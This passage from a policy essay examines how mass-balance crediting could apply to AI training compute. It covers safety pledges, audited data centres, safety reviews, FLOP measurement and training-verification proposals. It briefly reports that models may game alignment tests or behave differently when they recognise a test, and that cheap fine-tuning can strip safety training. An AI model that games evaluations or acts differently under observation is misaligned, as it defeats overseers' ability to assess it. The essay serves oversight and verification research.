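Later that year OpenAI told US senators that it had committed the 20% to AI safety over several years and was still upholding the commitment. This wording made the promise easier to keep, since work by any team could now count towards it. In April 2026 Tech Brew summarised an investigation by *The New Yorker*, which found that Superalignment had received about 1 to 2% of the company's compute, on its oldest hardware. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the magazine that the company would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects".

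The words "secured to date" also tie the promise to a fixed quantity of compute, while the company's total keeps growing. To use invented figures, if OpenAI had secured 100 units by July 2023 and went on to use 2,000 over the four years, 20 units would honour the pledge but be only 1% of what it used. So a reported share of 1 or 2% doesn't by itself prove a breach. Kahn's sources provide stronger evidence because they compared the team's compute with the July 2023 stock.

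A plastics certifier would have wanted most of the terms settled in advance: the quantity, the reconciliation period, which work counts, and how an hour on an old chip compares with an hour on a new one. With a three-month period and equal instalments, any shortfall in the first instalment would have shown by October 2023. OpenAI's four-year commitment runs until July 2027, so the company could in theory still make up the difference at the end.

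A more recent 20% figure is easy to confuse with the pledge. *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports on checks that OpenAI introduced in August 2026, when it also paused some of its most advanced training. Monitoring a model is a safety measure, but not research into controlling smarter ones. Without agreed categories, a company could use 20% more compute for monitoring and tell the public that it had kept a promise about research.

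Even if fully honoured, OpenAI's pledge would support only a claim about the company. OpenAI couldn't have assigned the chip-hours to its next product and called that product 20% safer.

### Work done in a secure data centre

The cloud provider with 30 million audited chip-hours out of 100 million can truthfully report that 30% of its chip-hours are audited. An auditor can check the figure, and it shows the provider's progress.

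A problem arises when the provider assigns those hours to a particular model. Customers care about a data centre's security mainly because thieves could steal a model's weights. If the developer trained the model in an unaudited building, a credit from an audited one won't stop a thief. The physical swap matters here because moving the model into the secure building would protect it.

Percentages can mislead even when the provider tracks everything correctly. A run might spend 90% of its chip-hours in a secure building and the last 10% in an ordinary one. A thief who takes the almost finished weights from the ordinary building gets nearly the whole benefit of the run. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fits on a one-terabyte portable drive. Security depends on the least secure place that ever held the weights, including the servers that answer customers' questions after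 training, so an average over chip-hours is a poor measure of it.

Audits of a building can also cover properties such as water use or staff pay. Saving a litre of water helps the local river equally whichever customer gets the credit. Credits for properties like these could move between customers much as carbon credits do, provided the label names the property.

### Two runs, one review

Two hypothetical training runs, A and B, use 10^26 FLOP each and the same data, and would produce equally capable models. Reviewers examine only run A, find instructions for making nerve agents in the data, and have the developer remove them.

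The developer's account now holds 10^26 FLOP of reviewed compute. Run B's main customer insists on a reviewed model and run A's doesn't, so the developer moves the credit from run A to run B. The accounts balance because one run was reviewed and one is credited as reviewed. But run B's model can still explain how to make a nerve agent, and the credit gives its customer a reason to trust it. By contrast, if a plastics producer moved a credit from one tonne of ethylene to another, the amount of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would not change.

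Proportional attribution doesn't help. Both models would go out labelled "50% reviewed", although one had a full review and the other had none.

The total benefit can also depend on which runs are reviewed. Suppose two runs use the same number of FLOP. One produces a translation model with a 0.1% chance of contributing to a serious accident, the other produces a hacking model with a 4% chance, and a review halves either risk. Across a thousand such pairs, the expected number of accidents is 41 with no reviews, 40.5 if only the translation models are reviewed, and 21 if only the hacking models are reviewed. Both review policies earn the same credit because the account counts FLOP.

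### What a safety review can attest today

A certificate for a reviewed run would also need a result that someone could enter in a ledger, but current outside reviews produce something closer to an expert's judgment than to a measurement.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the company's models pose a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means acting on aims that their developers didn't intend. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed that part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low as of July. They based this judgment mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling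 out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or cut passages, but it cut nothing. Examples that the company had left out of its public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than readers would conclude from the public evidence.

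METR had much more access for a second review, on AI that automates AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but the redactions leave outsiders relying on METR's judgement.

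Testing a single model before release doesn't give a clear pass-or-fail result either. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5, then Anthropic's newest model, on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit on what the model could do. METR judged, based partly on information from Anthropic, that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks.

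A careful certificate based on this work would name the models, the date, the evidence the reviewers saw and their degree of confidence. It would also have to give the reason for their conclusion, because "low risk, since the model isn't capable enough" stops being true when a more capable model arrives. That kind of finding should not carry over to the next model the way a chemical company's surplus bio-naphtha credit can carry over to the next quarter.

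In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that talk of verifying and auditing goes beyond what the science can support. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control, and a good score on a company's alignment tests may only show that the model learned to game them during training. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour, and explains the limits of each. One difficulty is that models may recognise a test and behave differently in it.

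Reviews are still useful. METR's work gave the public a more sceptical reading of the evidence than the company's own. But an auditor can't yet honestly convert such a reading into a number of certified FLOP.

### Safe models, and copies of them

The claim that a model is safe is stronger than the claim that somebody reviewed its training. How much harm a model can do depends on who uses it, which tools it can operate and what safeguards surround it. One company could run a model behind strict filters while another runs the same weights without any. Training compute therefore doesn't contain a quantity of safety that mass-balance accounting could track.

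The basic rule of mass balance, that no more can come out than went in, also fails for models. A plant that earns 70 tonnes of credit can sell 70 tonnes of credited plastic, and selling more would be fraud. But a developer can train one model and copy its weights a thousand times at almost no cost. If the review of the original was sound, it applies equally to every exact copy, so limiting the number of claims would serve no purpose. The review may no longer apply once somebody changes a copy.

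Fine-tuning, or further training on a small set of examples, can undo much of a model's safety training. In 2023 Qi, Zeng and colleagues did this to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. Such a change would barely show in an account based on compute. If a reviewed run took 10^26 FLOP and the later change took 10^20, 99.9999% of the compute used to train the final model would still count as reviewed.

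Distillation causes the opposite problem. A developer trains a new model on a stronger model's answers, which gives it some of the stronger model's abilities without copying its weights or repeating most of its compute. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, did this openly in January 2025, when it trained six smaller models on about 800,000 examples prepared with the help of its R1 model. Counting only the compute used to train the smaller models would have missed most of what made them capable. The stronger model's safeguards may not carry over to the new model, and its safety review certainly doesn't.

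A review of a model can therefore also apply to exact copies of its weights, but a changed or distilled model needs a new assessment. No multiplication factor can replace that assessment, because the right factor would depend on what the new developer did.

### How EU law treats cocoa from cleared forest

The EU's Deforestation Regulation rules out mass balance for cocoa, coffee, palm oil, soy, cattle, rubber and wood. It bars companies from selling these goods in the EU if they come from land deforested after 2020. The company that first places them on the market must give the location of every plot they came from.

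The April 2026 version of the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) explains that companies may not mix compliant goods with goods of unknown origin, or with goods from cleared land, at any step. The Commission prohibits this because mass balance can't guarantee that goods reaching the EU market are deforestation-free. If a shipment mixes soy from several hundred plots and one of them lost its forest in 2021, nobody may sell any of the shipment in the EU unless someone can identify and separate the soy from that plot. Under a mass-balance rule, the importer could have sold nearly all of it as deforestation-free.

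Companies may, however, freely mix compliant goods from different farms. If goods from several places are stored in the same silo, the importer must declare every place whose goods have entered since the silo was last empty, because the shipment might contain goods from any of them. According to MLex's *New EU deforestation guidance clarifies due diligence, product scope rules* (2026), most of the duties apply from 30 December 2026, and some businesses have until 30 June 2027.

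This case exposes a gap in the four conditions. Deforestation-free cocoa arguably meets all four, since forest loss does much the same damage whichever chocolate bar contains the cocoa. The law still doesn't allow mass balance, because uncredited cocoa would remain on sale. Mass balance works for plastics partly because ordinary fossil plastic is legal and society tolerates it while supplies of bio-naphtha grow. It can't work for a scheme meant to keep something off the market altogether.

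A product can have both kinds of property. According to Fairtrade's guidance on the Regulation (2026), Fairtrade cocoa is usually blended with other cocoa after import, during processing. If all the cocoa in the factory is deforestation-free, a chocolate maker can still keep a mass-balance account of the Fairtrade share.

Safety review of dangerous training runs should be treated like deforestation. People want the review in order to keep a harmful model from reaching the public, so an unreviewed run is comparable to cocoa grown on cleared land. A workable standard for a shared cluster could follow the soy rule and require every run above a certain size to pass review. Customers would then know that no such run had escaped review, even if they didn't know which chips did which work. If even one run of unknown status has used the cluster, nobody can say whether a given model trained there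 came from a reviewed run without better records.

### What the law attaches duties to

US state laws on advanced AI regulate developers and their models. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that several recent state laws require companies to publicly describe their safety practices. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, issue a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The Paypers, a financial news site, reports in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that New York places similar duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report an incident.

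Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers starting in 2028. In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster calls it the first state law with such a requirement.

None of the three laws sets a required share of safe compute, so a developer gains nothing under them by buying credits for someone else's audited chip-hours.

The system could still include compute accounts as disclosures. Dean and Larsen recommend that companies put their figures in the safety framework that SB 53 requires them to publish, and later in documents that carry real liability, such as financial reports. Executives would then have a reason to check the numbers before signing. This would be a good use of the law, but it wouldn't credit anything to a particular model.

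### The case for crediting it anyway

Safety audits cover only part of the industry, and refusing all credit until they cover all of it might slow their spread. A cloud provider could sell credits at a premium to pay for more audited capacity, much as the steelmaker does to pay for its next clean plant. If audited capacity costs $0.10 more per chip-hour, 30 million chip-hours a quarter would cost an extra $3 million. Customers who wanted to support better security could pay that premium even if their own jobs ran outside the audited buildings, and the provider could put any profit towards auditing its next building.

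This is the best argument for tradable credits in compute, and it holds for some properties. A company-wide figure for audited chip-hours can reward progress without implying that a particular model is safe. Straub and colleagues propose something similar for climate reports. They want companies to publish direct indicators of their progress, such as how much of an industry's key equipment or material has changed, next to their physical emissions. They think reporting some market instruments this way would be more transparent than including them in an emissions total. The audited share of a provider's chip-hours would work well as an indicator of this kind.

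Distance is a weaker reason for buying credits for compute than for aviation fuel. The firm in Nairobi couldn't cheaply move sustainable fuel to Kenya, but a developer there can rent chips in an audited building in Finland over the internet. The building may be full, or laws or contracts may require the developer to keep its data in Kenya. If neither applies, running the job in the audited building gives the developer protection that it wouldn't get at all from buying a credit.

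Safety reviews raise a harder problem, because chip-hours are a poor measure of danger. A developer that uses 100 million chip-hours in a year might use 50,000 of them to fine-tune a model on data about viruses. If it reviewed everything else, it could report 99.95% coverage even though it skipped the run most likely to help somebody start an epidemic. If customers or investors reward a high percentage, the developer has little reason to pay for a review of the last 0.05%, especially if that review might stop a product.

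A regulator could limit the damage by requiring a review of every run above a set size and of every run, however small, in named fields such as virology. Credits would then apply only to the remaining runs. The percentage would look less impressive because the developer could no longer count the reviews it had to do anyway, but it would show how much extra checking the credits had led to.

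## Measuring compute and recording which run used it

A rule that requires a safety review of every run above a set size needs a way to measure size. Developers commonly use two methods, one that starts from the chips and one that starts from the model.

The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

C = N × L × H × U

C is the total compute in FLOP, N is the number of chips, L is the number of seconds they ran, and H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second. U is the utilisation, the share of peak speed the chips reached on average. U is usually well below 100% because chips spend a lot of time waiting for data from memory or other chips.

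The model method ignores the chips:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, or weights, and D is the number of tokens, the fragments of text the model trains on. For each token, the forward pass, in which the model makes a prediction, takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the weights, takes about four.

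This formula suits dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token. Kimi K2 has roughly a trillion parameters but uses about 32 billion per token, so putting the full trillion into the formula would overstate its compute about thirtyfold.

### One run, counted both ways

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The model method gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, cites the same total and reports that the run used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips.

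Meta reported 30.84 million chip-hours, or about 78 days on roughly 16,000 chips, and a utilisation of 38 to 43%. An H100's peak is 989 trillion FLOP per second, so at 40% utilisation the hardware method gives 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, 16% more than the estimate from the token count. The chip-hours probably include restarts and later training stages that the token count leaves out.

Most of the risk of error in the hardware method comes from U. Monitoring software often reports a "utilisation" that measures only the share of time a chip was busy. A chip can be busy nearly 100% of the time while doing 40% of the arithmetic it is capable of. An auditor who used 100% for U in the Llama calculation would get 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

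### What the EU counts

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow developers to use either method. The general rule is to count all compute that contributes to what the model can do. The cumulative total determines whether a model poses "systemic risk", and an annex to the guidelines gives examples of what belongs in that total and what a developer may leave out.

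| Include | May leave out |
|---|---|
| All compute that directly updates the weights | Tests of the model, including attempts to provoke bad behaviour |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards | Generating synthetic data that anyone can access |
| Training any earlier models whose weights went into this one | Training a "parent" model whose answers the new model learns from |
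| | Training helper models, such as one that scores answers during reinforcement learning |
| | Research and failed experiments that only taught people something |
| | Repeating calculations to save memory |

If a developer generates 100 synthetic samples and trains on the best 10, the compute used to generate all 100 counts. Excluding the parent model's training compute is more surprising, because a distilled model depends heavily on its parent.

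The rule about earlier weights makes sense for a law about individual models, but it would not work in a mass-balance account. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and turns it into four separate models. Each model's total must include the base model's compute, so the four totals add up to at least 2 × 10^26 FLOP. A ledger built from those figures would show the base run's compute going in once and coming out four times. An account of certified compute should record the base run once and have the entries for later models refer to it.

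The estimate must be accurate to within 30% of the figure the developer reports, and the developer must document its assumptions. The European Commission allows this much error partly because developers may have to estimate before training has finished. If a developer reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the actual figure could be anywhere from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25, a range that includes the legal threshold. With the same margin, the cracker operator's 70 tonnes of credit could be anywhere from 49 to 91 tonnes.

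One of the Commission's own worked examples suggests that even 30% can be hard to achieve. The example estimates 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP for a language model with a billion parameters, based on 370,000 H100-hours and an assumed 50% utilisation. The Commission doesn't name the model, but the chip-hours match what Meta published for Llama 3.2 1B, which has 1.23 billion parameters and trained on up to 9 trillion tokens. For that model, the 6 × P × D formula gives about 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP, a tenth as much. A small model may use large chips inefficiently, and Meta also trained this one on the outputs of larger models, which may have taken up some of the chip time. An auditor who saw only one of the two figures would not know that the other was so different.

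These counting rules do not appear to have changed in 2026. *EU AI Act News* (2026), an update from the law firm Mayer Brown, gives two different 2026 dates for the guidelines but describes no new way of counting. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had not committed by April to updating the threshold itself, although experts and EU governments had urged it to.

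### Why honest counts differ

The largest routine difference comes from recomputation. The forward pass produces intermediate results that the backward pass uses. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and recalculate them. If a developer repeats the whole forward pass, each token takes eight operations per parameter instead of six, a third more.

Failed work adds to this. When a chip breaks, the developer restarts the run from the last saved copy of the weights and repeats the work done since then. Sometimes training goes wrong and the developer returns to a copy from several days earlier. By the logic of the EU guidelines, work that didn't affect the final weights needn't count.

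A developer could therefore honestly declare 10^25 FLOP for a run in which the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. Full recomputation could account for 3.3 × 10^24 of the difference, and restarts and abandoned stretches of training for the other 1.7 × 10^24.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that someone could exploit this kind of gap. A developer might claim full recomputation while storing the intermediate results, which would free a quarter of the declared operations for another job. An account of compute therefore needs both the total operations the chips performed and the total that counts towards the run, with an explanation for the difference. The cracker's operator similarly enters losses on a separate line.

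An auditor who calculates a run's FLOP from chip-hours also needs to know which number format the run used. Chips calculate faster with short, less precise numbers than with long, precise ones. An H100's peak is 989 trillion FLOP per second for 16-bit numbers and about twice that for 8-bit numbers. The European Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the format, so switching a run from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers might halve the chip-hours without changing the declared FLOP. An auditor who doesn't know about the switch and applies the 16-bit peak will report about half of the true figure.

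Reinforcement learning makes the model method unreliable. The model makes many attempts at a task, and the developer adjusts its weights to favour the successful ones. Suppose a dense model with 100 billion parameters generates 10 trillion tokens of attempts, and the developer trains it on 1 trillion of them. The training takes 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Generating the attempts takes only a forward pass per token, but it involves ten times as many tokens, so it adds 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Someone who applied the formula to the training tokens alone would miss more than three quarters of the compute. The same error occurs with synthetic data if the developer doesn't count the samples it discarded.

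### Comparing an hour on different chips

Cloud providers sell chip-hours, but some chips do far more work in an hour than others. An account that adds up chip-hours across several chip types needs a rate for converting between them, which serves the same purpose as the conversion factor in plastics. By peak 16-bit speed, an hour on an H100 is equivalent to about 3.2 hours on Nvidia's older A100. If a company promised its safety team a million chip-hours and delivered them on A100s, the team would get less than a third of the compute it would have had on H100s.

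Peak speed is a crude guide, though, because some chips get closer to their peak than others. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute*, compared two ratings of chips against the H100, one projected from the manufacturer's data sheet and the other their own published rating, calibrated with measurements. The two differed by +74.2% for AMD's MI300X, +10.5% for Nvidia's H200, −30.9% for the Muxi C500 and −31.1% for Huawei's Ascend 910B.

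Switching an account from one set of ratings to the other would change the value of an MI300X-hour by a factor of 1.7. The exchange rate between the MI300X and the Ascend would change by a factor of 2.5, because the switch would raise one chip's value and lower the other's. A provider with both kinds of chip could choose whichever ratings gave its audited building the larger share of the total.

The exact percentages are weak evidence because Li and colleagues developed the compute unit they recommend, their trial site in Shanghai had only ten servers, and nobody can reproduce their published ratings from data sheets alone. But the choice of unit is clearly unsettled. Li and colleagues found at least five public uses of the term "standard compute unit" with different meanings. One, intended for trading compute futures, equals an hour of 16-bit work on an H100.

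The study by Li and colleagues also compares the compute billed with what the chips could have delivered, a simple check that any account could use. The site's chips totaled 59.5 of the study's units. Over 720 hours at 78% use, they could have delivered about 33,400 unit-hours, and the operator billed 33,000. A bill for 50,000 would have exceeded what the chips could deliver even at full use.

It would be sensible to fix the table of exchange rates before the accounting period starts, and to keep the original chip-hours for each type of chip so that an auditor could redo the conversion. Accounting in measured FLOP mostly avoids the problem, but few customers are billed in FLOP.

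### Molecules and jobs

All these errors affect the measurement of how much compute a run used. Identifying which chips did the work is a separate problem, and one where a data centre has a large advantage over a chemical plant.

| | Naphtha in a steam cracker | A job on a computing cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | One molecule of ethylene is like any other | Each job has a number and an owner |
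| Location | The feed spreads through all the outputs | Software assigns the job to particular chips |
| Timing | Each delivery mixes with earlier and later ones | The log records when the job started and stopped |
| Payment | Customers pay for tonnes of product | Cloud customers usually pay for particular chips and hours |
| Later checks | Carbon-14 can show the share of biomass, but not whose biomass it was | Someone with the code, data and saved weights can repeat part of the work |

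Cloud providers already collect most of this information because they need it to send bills and find faults. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI chips on a four-point readiness scale, and gives billing records and similar data the top rating, "currently deployable". The main weakness of these records is that each provider has them only for its own customers, and no provider has them for chips that a developer owns and runs itself.

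Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, propose a way to audit such records for US export controls. For example, the government might let a foreign cloud provider buy American chips on condition that it sells no more than a set amount of compute to certain customers. The provider would gather its allocation logs and bills for each customer, calculate the FLOP with the hardware formula, and compare the total with the chip-hours it had billed. It would report twice a year to the government or an accredited auditor.

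A customer might rent 8,000 H100s for 30 days and run them at 40% utilisation. The bill should show 5.76 million chip-hours, and the formula gives 8.2 × 10^24 FLOP. If the logs showed 8,000 chips but the bill showed only 3 million chip-hours, the auditor would ask about the discrepancy.

Avellar and Grunewald think such audits could start within about a year. They call the method novel, rate its effectiveness as medium, and rate the access it needs as "relatively invasive". A sophisticated customer could still get around it, for instance by splitting its work among several providers.

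This audit covers only the customer's total, so it can't show whether the 8.2 × 10^24 FLOP went into one model or twenty. The logs behind the total are more detailed, but to turn them into run-level records, the provider has to keep the separate entries for each job and the developer has to state which jobs belong to which run. Two reports a year would be too slow for a customer who needs to know about a model before its release, so a certificate for a particular run would need its own check when the run ends.

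### Tying the weights to the work

A log can show that job 4,817 ran on certain chips in March, but not that the job produced the weights file on sale in June. Linking the two requires a hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anyone alters the file. Suppose reviewers remove dangerous material from run A's training data and record the hash of the cleaned version. If a trustworthy record links that hash to a particular set of weights, nobody can pass off the model from an unreviewed run B as the reviewed one.

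*Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes AICert, an early prototype developed jointly by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, and the security company Mithril. AICert uses a Trusted Platform Module, a small security chip that most servers already contain. When the server starts, the module takes hashes of the server's software, which reveal any tampering. It then issues a certificate that binds the finished weights to the code, the data and the amount of compute. This kind of evidence from hardware is called attestation. In 2024 AICert worked only for fine-tuning on Microsoft's cloud, and no third party had audited it.

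A stricter approach runs the training itself inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor designed so that even the machine's owner can't alter it. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found this impractical. Training a fairly small image model that way took 31 times as long as normal, and large language models didn't fit in the sealed memory.

AFTune trains models on ordinary chips and uses a sealed processor only for spot checks. It divides the training into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model for a few steps. During training, the cloud provider saves the numbers that enter and leave each block and sends the customer their hashes. The customer later picks some blocks, and the sealed processor recalculates them and compares the results. The provider can't rewrite a block after learning it was picked, because the customer already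 has the hashes.

AFTune lengthened training by 11 to 36% on two language models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. It also stored 131 to 304 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples, so a million examples would need roughly 64 to 148 terabytes of storage.

Customers are more likely to catch a provider that has tampered with more blocks. A customer who checks 10 of 1,000 blocks has about a 65% chance of finding at least one tampered block if the provider altered 100, but only a 1% chance if it altered one. A provider that skipped much of the work would probably get caught, while one that slipped a small amount of bad data into one step might not. Customers can improve their odds by choosing which blocks to check based on what worries them most.

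The most ambitious proposal would let a developer prove mathematically how it trained a model without showing the model to the auditor. It relies on zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the underlying data. In the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the developer publishes hashes of its data, starting weights and training procedure before the run begins. During the run, it publishes hashes of intermediate results, and the auditor's device records the traffic between servers. The auditor then picks steps at random, and the developer must prove that the declared procedure produced the results of those steps. Each proof could also include a running count of FLOP, so a developer that had committed to a limit couldn't pass after exceeding it.

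They estimate the cost at about 2 to 10% of the training budget, or $2 million to $10 million for a $100 million run the size of Llama 3.1 405B. Most of that pays for making the chips give exactly the same answer every time, which ordinary training doesn't require. They expect a working proof of concept to take about 36 months.

These figures are estimates for a system that nobody has built. Other researchers earlier put the overhead of such proofs at about 500,000 times the compute used for the training. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list thirteen open problems, and the riskiest is that nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass for a model with even a million parameters. Their design also doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models (which use only some of their weights per token), reinforcement learning, or runs spread over several data centres, so it leaves out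 a lot of what the leading developers do. Ansari puts cryptographic proof of training among the least mature of the 20 mechanisms.

None of these systems shows, on its own, that a run took place in an audited building. Each advanced AI chip contains a unique secret key that it can use to prove its identity. An auditor could list the chips in the building and later check that those chips had signed the run's records. This combination is untested, but current chips already support the identity checks it needs.

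### Reasons to keep less than a full record

Plastics makers use mass balance mainly because they can't tell where the bio-naphtha went. That reason mostly doesn't apply to a run on one cooperative provider's chips, because a data centre operator can track which job used them. The provider can keep an audited job separate in its records from the day the job starts, for little more than the cost of storing the logs. A provider that deleted the logs and then offered customers a mass-balance credit would be asking them to accept uncertainty it had created.

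Of the three practical difficulties that remain, confidentiality is the strongest reason to report only totals. A detailed log could show a rival when a developer started a large run and how big it was. Repeating part of the work reveals even more, since it requires access to the code and weights. Scher and Thiergart suggest doing this in a data centre that both sides trust, but admit that one would be hard to set up between rival governments. The problem is smaller for ordinary commercial claims, because an auditor can read the logs under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the conclusion, as financial auditors do.

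The second difficulty is that a developer may use several providers, or train on its own chips and rent others for reinforcement learning. Avellar and Grunewald propose that cloud providers share information, as banks do to detect fraud, because a customer trying to evade a limit won't volunteer records of the compute it used elsewhere. Certification is easier in this respect because a developer that wants a certificate has a reason to collect the records from all its providers. If one provider can't supply them, the auditor can refuse to certify the run.

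Mistrust of the logs is harder to deal with. The people who write them often benefit from what they show, and Ansari points out that the existing legal thresholds all rely on developers' self-reported figures. Physical evidence can mislead too. In a 2026 case that Avellar and Grunewald describe, US prosecutors accused three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of smuggling chips to China and showing inspectors dummy servers with copied serial numbers.

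Chips that counted their own operations would reduce the need to rely on what operators report. The H100 already has such counters, but its makers designed them for finding faults, and software can access them. Ansari cites an estimate that tamper-resistant versions would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take four more years for enough chips to have them.

Mass balance wouldn't solve this problem, because it also needs accurate logs. An operator that falsely records a job as having run in its audited building corrupts the run's record and can inflate the building's total in the same way. The total is somewhat easier to check, since an inspector can count the chips and read the electricity meter without knowing anything about individual jobs.

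## Keeping an account of certified compute: a worked example

A cloud provider with accurate logs could report that 20%, 40%, 80% or 100% of the same training run was certified, depending on its accounting rules. The example below uses invented quantities, and the design rules drawn from it are untested.

The provider has two data centres, and only one has passed a security audit. The certified property is "done in an audited data centre", which describes the building, not the model. In one quarter the provider's chips perform 10 × 10^26 FLOP, 4 × 10^26 of it in the audited centre. At 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s per chip, the total would keep about 320,000 chips busy for ninety days.

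Run A trains a new frontier model, run B fine-tunes an older one, and run C answers users' questions without training a model. Run A uses 5 × 10^26 FLOP. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), 10^26 FLOP has become a standard threshold for extra scrutiny.

| Work done (10^26 FLOP) | Run A | Run B | Run C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audited centre | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
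| Unaudited centre | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 5 | 2 | 3 | 10 |

### One run, four certified shares

The next table shows the certified share of each run under four rules. The books balance every time.

| Rule | Run A | Run B | Run C | Credits used (10^26 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical record of each run | 20% | 0% | 100% | 4 |
| Proportional attribution | 40% | 40% | 40% | 4 |
| Free attribution, everything to run A | 80% | 0% | 0% | 4 |
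| The same, plus 1 × 10^26 of outside certificates | 100% | 0% | 0% | 5 |

The 20% means a fifth of run A's work was done in the audited centre, so the weights must also have spent time in a building that nobody had audited. For a regulator worried about theft, that matters more than the percentage, so the record should also list the buildings and dates.

The provider could take the 20% from its job logs. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a more ambitious method, in which secure processors attach a "receipt" to each intermediate result of training, recording how much computing went into it. An auditor could trace the receipts back to the model's random starting weights and add them up. If each receipt also identified the building, the auditor could calculate the certified share from the same records. The system would need detailed tracking to avoid double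 counting, for example when one result feeds into two later ones.

Proportional attribution gives 40%, the provider's overall audit coverage. A regulator could use this figure to see whether the provider is moving its business into audited centres. But it is wrong for each of the three runs, since run B took place entirely outside the audited centre and run C entirely inside it.

The 80% mostly shows how the provider chose to use its credits. A regulator can work out what the totals alone imply about a run. If S is the certified work, T the total work and a the size of the run, the part of the run that physically took place in the audited centre must lie between

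max(0, S + a − T) and min(S, a)

For run A, with S = 4, T = 10 and a = 5, the limits are 0 and 4 × 10^26 FLOP, or 0% and 80% of the run. Free attribution therefore gives run A the highest share that the totals allow, which would be accurate only if the audited centre had worked on nothing else. The lower limit rises above zero only when the certified work exceeds all the work done on other runs. If the audited centre had done 7 × 10^26 FLOP, at least 2 × 10^26 of run A's 5 × 10^26 FLOP must have been done there, and a regulator could rely on a minimum of 40% without seeing any job logs.

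The 100% figure is physically impossible because the audited centre didn't do enough work that quarter. The regulator can infer from it that another company did 10^26 FLOP in an audited building and sold the certificate. If certificates cost $0.10 per chip-hour, this one would cost about $7 million, or 1% of run A's computing bill at $2 per chip-hour. A provider could certify the whole run with outside certificates for about $35 million, without auditing any building of its own.

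Run C's customers lose out when run A takes all the credits. Their work ran in the audited centre all quarter, but the provider must report its certified share as 0%. If the customers learn where their work ran and truthfully advertise it, the claims for runs A and C will together cover 7 × 10^26 FLOP of audited work, when only 4 × 10^26 FLOP exists.

### The property and the unit

Straub and colleagues break the design of a mass-balance account into seven decisions: which inputs qualify, over what period the books must balance, how far credits may travel, how to group the outputs, how to divide credit between groups, how to assign it within a group, and what form the result takes. The buyer must then decide how to word the claim. The list is for greenhouse-gas accounts, but anyone designing a compute account faces the same choices.

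Straub and colleagues use the term "controlled mass balance" for an account that sets minimum criteria for its inputs instead of accepting any input. A compute account needs such criteria because "audited" means little unless the account specifies the security standard, the parts of the building covered and the dates the audit is valid. If the audit lapsed on day 60 and the centre ran at a steady rate, only about 2.7 × 10^26 of its 4 × 10^26 FLOP would qualify.

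The account also needs a single unit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) uses "hardware FLOP" for all the operations the chips perform and "model FLOP" for only the unique operations, excluding recomputation. With full recomputation, a provider that earned credits in hardware FLOP and measured its customers' runs in model FLOP would gain a third more credit than it should. Model FLOP is the better unit for both credits and runs, because repeated calculations then earn no credit.

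Some providers won't have good measurements of utilisation. Avellar and Grunewald would let them apply a default utilisation to the billed hours, or estimate the work from power use. In a certified-compute account, the default should be low for audited work and high for everything else, so that poor records never increase the certified share.

### Boundary and period

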